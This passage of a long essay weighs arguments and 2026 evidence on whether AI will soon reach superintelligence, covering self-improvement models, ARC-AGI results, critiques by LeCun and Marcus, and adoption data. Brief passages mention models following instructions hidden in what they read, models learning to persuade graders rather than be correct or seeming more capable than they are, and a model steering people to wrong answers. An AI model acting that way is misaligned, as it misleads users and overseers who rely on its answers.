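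METR's measurement is weak evidence of compounding for another reason. It compares the average pace since October 2025 with the average pace before, and a single step up to a new steady pace could produce the same result. Compounding would make the pace keep rising within the recent period, but there are too few models to measure that reliably.

Ord adds that each turn of the loop takes time, because researchers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of each turn the generation time and proves that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four in a year, however large each improvement is.

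This is stronger evidence against a literal singularity than against superintelligence. Four very large improvements could still transform what AI can do, and Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential even when the generation time is fixed. Some cycles of improvement are also shorter than a full training run, such as improving the software that lets a model use tools. Still, superintelligence within a year would have to come from a small number of major model generations.

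Growth in these models also doesn't translate directly into growth in intelligence. Ord points out that when *A* stands for efficiency, the models describe an "efficiency explosion" in which the same chips run more and more AI researchers, each as good as before. He considers this something of a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the models don't predict how much more intelligent it would become.

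### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, targets the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- A claim this extraordinary needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find.
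- One slow part of a process can hold back all the others.
- Physical limits, such as how small a transistor can be, eventually stop growth.
- Large improvements in hardware have produced much smaller improvements in intelligence.

Thorstad then argues that the defences offered by Chalmers and Bostrom are too weak to overcome these doubts. Bostrom's defence uses an equation in which the rate at which intelligence improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further gains. Bostrom considered a case in which intelligence doubles every 18 months under constant human effort, which means that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. Once the AI supplies the effort, a system twice as intelligent puts twice the effort into a problem half as difficult. It therefore improves four times as fast, so growth becomes explosive.

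Thorstad rejects the assumption behind this. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of his paper, he argues that improvements in hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence over the past fifty years, so recalcitrance has been rising rather than falling. If he is right, Bostrom's equation doesn't support his conclusion.

One reply is that diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion. The growth model above includes them, through β, and still explodes if AI labour grows fast enough to offset them. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that growth in the wider economy could explode even if doubling all the inputs that can accumulate, such as machines and AI workers, directly raised output by only about 60%, with new ideas making up the rest. Thorstad claims only that defenders of an explosion have to show that growth is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, not that diminishing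 returns make an explosion impossible.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* supports him on this point. It argues that Erdil and Besiroglu reach their result only through "a few mammoth assumptions", starting with the idea that the spread of knowledge can fully offset diminishing returns to machines and labour. That is a fair criticism of forecasts for the whole economy, where land, energy and people are hard to multiply. It applies less to an acceleration in software alone, because programs are easy to copy, although experiments still need chips.

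Thorstad's claim about hardware is hard to assess because whether gains in intelligence are diminishing depends on the scale used to measure them. Each doubling of a chess program's computing power has tended to add a similar number of rating points, which looks like a diminishing return. But every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so the same record looks like rapid growth when measured in odds. Without a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in intelligence, neither side can use this record to show that recalcitrance has been rising or falling.

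Thorstad's paper also came out before companies had much evidence of AI speeding up AI research. Evidence since then supports the existence of a feedback loop, which is compatible with his argument. It does not show that the loop can sustain itself, and the most relevant estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for that. His demand for better evidence is therefore still reasonable. But the growth he doubts is more extreme than superintelligence requires. A burst of progress that fades after a few years would be consistent with his scepticism and could still produce AI that greatly outperforms people.

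### From AI research to everything else

If the loop works, it will probably first produce a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Reaching Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, is a separate step. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Project's model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research, so any evidence of faster AI research makes the model predict superintelligence sooner. Many people with longer timelines reject that assumption.

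He argues that METR's findings at Anthropic are irrelevant to this dispute because they concern only the automation of AI research. Someone who already thought AI would stop improving before it mastered other fields has no reason to change their mind.

This seems right, though faster research would still help with any part of the step that is research. If getting from SAR to TED-AI takes ten years of research at today's pace, a tenfold speedup would cut that to one year. But if it takes ten years to collect data from hospitals and companies, the same speedup might save almost nothing. The dispute is about which case is closer to the truth.

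Cunningham and colleagues model this distinction by separating narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which have value across the economy. In their model, only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's ability in law or management rose slowly. They think this uneven acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term, and that it would mostly benefit software, mathematics, games and other fields with easily checked answers.

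Feedback is much scarcer for skills that computers can't check quickly. Suppose a model needs a million attempts to learn a skill, and a computer can check each attempt in one minute. A thousand computers can finish the job in 17 hours. If the skill is choosing a company's strategy, a company has to follow each strategy for perhaps two years, and a recession or a new rival may affect the result more than the strategy does. More AI researchers wouldn't shorten those two years.

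Speed in AI research also might not carry over to fields that depend on physical experiments, such as biology. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) illustrates why with a simulation of agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but each test took the same time however intelligent the agent was. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time in a digital field and 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long. The result largely follows from these assumptions about test time, so the simulation can't show how slow real experiments have to be. A more capable AI might design quicker tests or combine several in one.

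The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion with a model that covers fields from cancer treatment to software design. How much AI helps a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. All three vary between fields, so a measurement from AI research is a poor guide to other fields.

The best reason to think that AI could overcome the shortage of feedback is that people learn well from little of it. A doctor becomes competent after seeing thousands of patients rather than millions, and a manager may learn from a handful of serious mistakes. If an algorithm learned as efficiently as people do, the scarcity of data would matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a narrow AI researcher, working only to raise benchmark scores, might discover a method that lets models learn from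 a few examples while people are using them. Progress on benchmarks could then quickly lead to progress on many other tasks.

Automated researchers could discover how to make AI learn from very little feedback, but the growth models don't predict when. The models measure how quickly AI gets cheaper or better at work it can already learn, whereas learning from very little feedback may need a new idea. Automated researchers could find one in a month, or spend years making existing methods more efficient. This uncertainty is larger than the uncertainty about the acceleration, so a forecast that gives SAR and TED-AI nearly the same date needs a separate argument for why TED-AI would follow so soon.

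### The evaluation problem

Even if AI became better than every expert, it might be hard to confirm. A teacher can judge a student's essay because the teacher knows more than the student. When an AI system is more capable than its judges, they may not be able to tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or an insight they can't follow.

The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues defines superintelligence using a test that nobody could carry out, a comparison with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. The Legg-Hutter score doesn't help in practice either, because it weights each task by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and no general method can find that length.

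Evaluation matters during training as well. If a company rewards a model for answers that experts like, the model learns what persuades experts, which beyond a certain point may no longer be what is correct. Other AI models could do the grading, but then someone has to know whether their grades are correct. Practice in simulations avoids the need for expert opinion, but what the model learns is only as accurate as the simulation. If it learned to manage an economy in an inaccurate simulation, its methods might not work in a real one.

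The problem is mild where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The proof assistant Lean can certify a proof that nobody can yet explain in full. Forecasting also gives a clear signal without expert judgment, since a company can ask a model what will happen and wait to see. The wait is short for next week's weather, but it could be forty years for a pension reform, and even then nobody would know what would have happened under a different policy.

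In fields like this, developers could train a superhuman adviser without realising it, or train a mediocre one that convinced everybody it was superhuman.

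## What do sceptics say current AI lacks?

Some critics think present methods will stop short of superintelligence no matter how much computing power companies add. They think the resulting systems lack abilities that intelligence needs, such as continuing to learn, understanding the physical world or forming new concepts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats the limits of current approaches as one of the main points that divide forecasters, and adds that people in the same organisation often disagree even when they look at the same data.

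Part of the sceptical case is widely accepted. Companies now pretrain a large model to predict human-made data, fine-tune it in several stages and then freeze its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. When people use the model, it can reason at length, look things up and run tools. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a "relatively broad consensus" that this approach is insufficient for human-level AGI. The missing ingredients they list include learning that continues after training, a much larger working memory and sound decision-making in interactive settings.

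They still take superintelligence seriously, mainly because researchers may be able to add these ingredients to the present method. Large teams with access to the best models are already trying. The method has also changed a lot without being replaced. Over the past year, later training stages, often on artificial tasks, have started to use at least as much computing power as pretraining. AI that falls short of AGI could help with the remaining research. Even if individual systems stalled near human level, companies could run millions of fast copies, which together might outperform any human organisation.

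### Puzzles nobody has seen before

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A system that has memorised enough could do well on most tests without much intelligence in this sense. Chollet therefore designed ARC-AGI, a series of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

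ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, held that AGI still needed new ideas. The best entry in its 2025 contest scored 24% on the second version of the tests (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. The best models at first scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described recurring mistakes behind those scores. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics. That month ARC Prize still described the games as hard for today's AI.

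GPT-6 Astra changed this in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores because the result depends on the harness, the software around the model. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets long.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
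|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | May | Below 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the near-perfect score owed a lot to OpenAI's software, and notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The gap between the scores with the two harnesses is large, but human players are also allowed to remember their own reasoning. Even Astra's lower score was eight times what GPT-5.6 Sol scored about two months earlier, so anyone who expected present methods to stay stuck on unfamiliar puzzles was wrong.

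The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell worries that a system can get the right answer with the wrong rule. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), she and her colleagues asked models to explain how they had solved ARC-style grids. Some models matched human accuracy when given the grids as text, but their stated rules often relied on superficial shortcuts and captured the intended idea much less often than people's rules did. This objection applies to any test that counts only correct answers. It has less force against Astra's results on the games, because a player with a bad rule soon makes a bad move. ARC Prize also found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

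### Learning after training

A model with frozen parameters doesn't get better at a job over months the way a new employee does. Retraining it on each day's work is hard because new training can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that AGI was close, mainly because AI models don't learn on the job as people do. He compared today's models to saxophone students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next one, who has never held a saxophone. Patel doubted that anyone could learn to play this way, however good the instructions. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as well as people do.

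Instructions have worked better than the comparison suggests, at least over a few hours. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its past reasoning and condense long conversations. With both settings on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

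*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn ARC-AGI-3 games only through their context (the text a model can see at once) and their own files. Each agent tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of moves, then records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without adjusting the model's parameters on the test games.

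The lack of continual learning is therefore no longer a good reason to expect AI to fail at tasks that take an afternoon. The objection still holds for work that lasts months, because an agent's files keep growing, it can read only part of them at a time, and some of what an experienced employee knows is hard to write down. Genewein and colleagues note that some people count reusable notes as continual learning in the widest sense, so two people can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether AI learns continually. It would be more useful than debating the definition to give agents and new employees the same job for six months and compare how much each improves.

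Patel has become less sceptical. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Learning from few examples

A related objection is that AI needs far too much data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the independent researcher Vakde calls sample efficiency (how much a system learns from each example) the most important problem in AI today. If this problem can't be solved, AI should do well where data is plentiful and badly where it is scarce.

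Vakde's own experiment suggests that present methods can do more with little data than many people assumed. He trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, the model solved 44% of the first ARC test. It solved only 7% of the second version, but Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on that version's public leaderboard in the 2026 contest. The puzzles suit this approach, though, because every concept needed for the test also appears in the training set.

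Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. This comparison measures how quickly it learned each game, but not what it had learned before, which may have included a very large number of other games. On Chollet's definition, that earlier practice should count against it.

Sceptics are right that training uses far more data than a person ever sees, but it's less clear that this prevents superintelligence. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing about 44 million games against itself, far more than any person could play. A model also has to be trained only once. Suppose it needs a thousand times as many examples as a person to learn a job, and a company then runs a million copies of it. The company has used a thousandth as many examples per worker as people need. This advantage disappears where the examples don't exist, as with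 decisions that take years to show results.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the broadest case against language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers them a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs. He wants AI to have a world model, which predicts how the system's actions would change the world.

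In a September conference talk covered in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun argued that predicting every pixel of a video would not be enough, because many details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, are unpredictable and don't matter. His systems instead learn to predict an abstract summary of what comes next.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out LeCun's best-known argument, which compares the amount of text used to train a large language model with the amount of visual data a young child takes in. A model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at about three bytes each. That is up to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through sight alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never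 produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Most of what the eyes send each second repeats what they sent the second before, so a terabyte of sight may teach less than a terabyte of text. People who are blind from birth grow up with ordinary intelligence, so all this visual data can't be necessary for it. Leading models also learn from images and from the results of their own actions, so a limit on learning from text alone would not apply to them.

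The calculation also weakens another of LeCun's comparisons. In Seoul in October, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions (IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports the speech). But if a child has absorbed as much data by age four as a language model gets in training, the teenager is adding those few hours to sixteen or more years of data-rich experience. An AI with comparable experience of the physical world might also learn to drive quickly.

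Later results contradict one of LeCun's earlier arguments. In a 2023 talk, he said that errors in language models build up, because if each token has a chance *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which is close to zero for long answers. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often correct their mistakes partway through an answer, which helps them solve problems that take far more than ten thousand tokens.

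LeCun now says that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable than most of the real world. His objection still holds for robots and cars. Driverless taxis, for example, operate in several cities but only within limited areas. The objection matters less for superintelligence, which concerns cognitive tasks. To extend it to law or theoretical physics, LeCun would have to show that these fields need a feel for the physical world that a model can't get from its present training. Recent results in mathematics make that harder to argue.

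### Reliability in unfamiliar situations

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described an experiment in which he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person would have understood the rule as "copy everything", but when he gave the network an odd number, it copied the other digits and still put 0 at the end.

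Marcus has long thought that the remedy is to let AI manipulate explicit symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and its symbolic world models extraordinarily vindicating. He considers the key question to be how robust this ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI knows, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, so the model's success could mean either that ordinary training eventually produces symbolic reasoning or that OpenAI added something closer to what Marcus recommended.

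Much of the evidence supports him on reliability. Leading models still guess when they lack the relevant facts, and AI agents inside OpenAI fail at many tasks that would take a researcher an afternoon. But it is hard to test how models perform outside their training data, because companies don't publish that data. A critic can therefore attribute any success to similar training examples and any failure to their absence.

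To his credit, Marcus has also made testable predictions. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing long programs without bugs and learning almost any new video game within hours. In September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. Some now look close. Astra learns simple games quickly. Another task is to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which resembles what AI has started to do in Lean.

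By November, Marcus was focusing more on the economics. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) accepts that reliability may be improving but argues that it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions companies are investing. Even if he is right, the technology could still reach superintelligence later, after many investors have lost their money.

### Forming new concepts

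Genewein and colleagues discuss another obstacle, the abstraction barrier, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed. Today's models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models may be able to recombine these concepts but not form new ones from raw data. If so, rapid progress on benchmarks would come from mastering what people already understand, and could slow once AI had done so.

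Some sceptics use a thought experiment to illustrate what current AI lacks. Suppose a company trained a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

That seems right, but the comparison is unfair, because no single person in 1600 could have worked out general relativity either. It took many people about three centuries. A better test would be to train a model on text from before 1905 and see whether it could find special relativity, which Einstein published that year. Even this would be difficult, because much less text survives from before 1905 than companies now use to train models.

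The strongest form of Lerchner's claim is too vague to test. He argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts without "an experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality. Nobody has a clear way to tell a new concept from a clever combination of old ones. Someone who accepts the claim can call Claude's main idea in the Riemann proof a recombination, because it was modelled on an older method, while someone who rejects the claim can call the same idea a new concept. A fair test would need a criterion that both sides accept before they see the result.

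ARC Prize's organisers now say that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. They are developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. They aim to launch it in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

A narrower version of the barrier is easier to defend. Experiments to confirm new physical concepts are slow, so if superintelligence depends on many such concepts, the experiments limit how soon it can arrive.

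### Would filling the gaps take a breakthrough?

Many people who expect superintelligence accept that AI still lacks something but reply that researchers will add it. *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* makes this argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It gives the examples of image recognition, the board game Go and fluent conversation, which computers failed at for years until a new design or a larger model succeeded. In July 2025, models still struggled with the long-term memory and planning needed to play Pokémon, and the essay suggested that companies were probably on track to fix this. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed within a year.

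The essay's examples show that obstacles can be overcome, but they are a poor guide to how long the next one will last. Computers struggled for decades to tell a cat from a car before AlexNet succeeded in 2012. AlexNet combined existing ideas with more data and faster chips, so even a fairly modest change can take decades to arrive.

Several remaining problems may also be harder to fix than a missing memory. Genewein and colleagues give these examples of weaknesses that might require major changes, because they could come from training on large collections of existing data:

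- Models make things up, partly because training text doesn't mark how uncertain each statement is.
- Attackers can hide instructions in material that a model reads, and the model may follow them.
- Records of other people's actions don't contain enough information about cause and effect for a model to learn good decisions by imitation.

All of these weaknesses have shrunk to some degree in newer models, but nobody knows whether they will keep shrinking until they no longer matter. Self-driving cars show how slow such progress can be. In 2007, six driverless cars completed a 60-mile course through mock city traffic in a contest run by the US military's research agency. The technology has become much better, but 19 years later LeCun can still say that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

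## Would more intelligent AI change the world quickly?

Marcus, LeCun and other critics of present methods expect AI itself to fall short. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, think that even if AI keeps improving rapidly, its effects will come slowly, because people and organisations take decades to change how they work. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society.

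### From methods to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that forecasts of rapid change often run together. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan gives an AI example of each:

1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. In early adoption, individuals start using the products, for instance to make simple apps.
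4. In adaptation, habits, organisations and laws change to suit the technology. His example is "extreme personalization".

Each step can happen only so fast, and the last, in which organizations adapt to the technology, is usually the slowest. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after their owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor accordingly. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

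They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. But such a barrier can fall quickly. Use of reasoning rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, without users having to learn anything.

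Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what happens after AI improves, so news about AI capabilities barely affects it. They found it strange that they gained supporters because people were disappointed with GPT-5. By the same logic, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence against their argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more careful about recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they held that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor,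 Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation that will regularly test for recursive self-improvement. The normal-technology view therefore depends partly on how strong the feedback loop in AI research is.

### How much room is there above human experts?

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far outperform people at most real-world tasks the way it does in chess. Their testable predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools. Calculating more moves keeps helping in chess, but they argue that a good forecasting team can extract nearly everything the evidence contains, and that the rest of the outcome depends on chance.

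Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had no reason to give people the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from training and tools rather than biology, so the human level rises as tools improve. This is true, but it could make their prediction impossible to test. A team allowed to use the best AI forecaster can always match it by copying its answers, so the prediction is meaningful only if the tools really are simple.

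*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on human expertise to see how far an AI could surpass it. Some of that research suggests a limit. People become experts where the same cues keep predicting the same outcomes and feedback comes quickly, which is why weather forecasters become skilled and intelligence analysts often don't. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting has practically no such regularities to learn, and an AI can't learn regularities that don't exist.

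But people aren't necessarily near that limit. Sotala cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the best amateurs, called superforecasters, beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. The superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. The analysts' record was therefore not the limit of forecasting accuracy. The superforecasters were human, though, so their success fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability as well as it fits Sotala's.

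AI has not yet passed the best people. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander compares forecasters on a scale based on results from the forecasting site Metaculus:

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Saying 50% every time | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without extra software | 20 |
| Best AI forecasting system | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
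| Best human team | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

AI scores are rising rapidly, and Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. Daniel Reeves, who expects a plateau, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% at predicting sports results and box-office revenue. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. On the mostly geopolitical Metaculus questions, human professionals have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest is possible.

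Alexander estimates the ceiling by analogy. If AI ends up as far ahead of the best people as prediction markets are ahead of simple statistical models, it will score about 56. An analogy with chess gives 85. For events that a market rated at 50% and that later happened, AI with these scores would have given average probabilities of 54% and 62%, respectively. These numbers are only a rough guide because much of his calculation was informal.

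An AI that averages 54% can still disagree widely with the market. Suppose it gives a probability of 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half, and its odds are right. It would differ from the market by 14 points every time. Events it rates at 64% happen more often than those it rates at 36%, so its average on the events that happen would be 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or 54%. Dan Gardner, who co-wrote a book on superforecasting with Tetlock, notes in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that forecasts a few percent better than most people's can earn billions on the stock market. But a government deciding whether to prepare for a war would still face most of the uncertainty it faces today.

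The prediction about persuasion looks weaker. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them. Claude was better at steering them towards both right and wrong answers, even though the human persuaders could earn bonuses. But those persuaders were untrained, and the quiz takers had only a small bonus to lose. The experiment doesn't refute the prediction, though it tested a model that is now very old.

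Even if both ceilings are real, they apply to only two tasks. Mathematics evidently had plenty of room to improve on what people had achieved, and nobody has measured how much room there is in management, law or engineering design.

### What the adoption figures can settle

By late 2026, many people use AI at work, but most don't use it much. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees use it at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, according to the Census Bureau, a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

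Companies have also had trouble turning AI use into profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

These figures fit the normal-technology view well, but they are poor evidence against forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, because those forecasters expect AI research to change first. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is evidence only against the view that today's AI has already transformed the economy. Economic growth is also a poor test. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were building data centres, but building them doesn't show that AI is useful.

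Counting users has a different flaw, because a business counts as one user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI agents do half the firm's work. McKinsey's question has the same problem, since a company would still answer "yes" if its gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 20%.

Revenue is more informative, because heavy users pay more. Fortune reported from Anthropic's securities filing that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This twelvefold growth suggests that customers are finding uses for AI quickly. But at that rate, $68 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue equals only about 0.2% of US output, and some of it comes from start-ups spending their investors' money.

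Evidence from the next two years could distinguish between the views. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its latest rate of 47% a quarter, it would reach about $1.5 trillion a year by late 2028. If growth fell to 10% a quarter, it would reach about $150 billion, which would make Anthropic a huge business and AI a fairly normal technology. Productivity would be a second test. Customers won't go on spending trillions on AI that doesn't help them produce more, so if revenue kept booming without a rise in productivity, the boom would probably end in a crash.

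### Which parts of research AI speeds up

The most ambitious forecasts, such as a century of technological progress in a decade, depend on faster scientific discovery. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, 68% of the scientists also used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

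*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that participants in a survey of 251 people felt almost twice as fast at research tasks with AI. They thought that without it, programming would take nearly three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long. But about 45% said that the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited AI's value.

People who join a programme for ChatGPT users probably like it more than most, and they may overestimate how much it helps them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, found a smaller gain. It surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. If their week would otherwise have taken 45 hours, AI makes them about 1.2 times as fast overall. Both results could be true, because a tool that halves the time for some tasks saves seven hours if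 those tasks used to take fourteen.

Laboratory work has sped up much less, as Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists now have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and more results to verify. More good ideas add little when there are too few experiments to test them. Scientists may also be keeping their hardest problems for themselves. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well and less on what they consider hardest.

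Narayanan adds that individual researchers have been growing more productive for years, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If everyone consults similar models, their ideas may also become more alike. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the companies that rely on AI for research.

The surveyed scientists expect much less acceleration than the most ambitious forecasts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that Liao and colleagues asked respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About half expected AI to bring it forward by three to six years. That would make discovery 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast, whereas a century of progress in a decade requires a factor of ten. These are guesses, and the respondents may have had today's models in mind rather than much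 better ones. But they are enthusiastic about AI and know what takes time in their own fields.

### Right about direction, uncertain about speed

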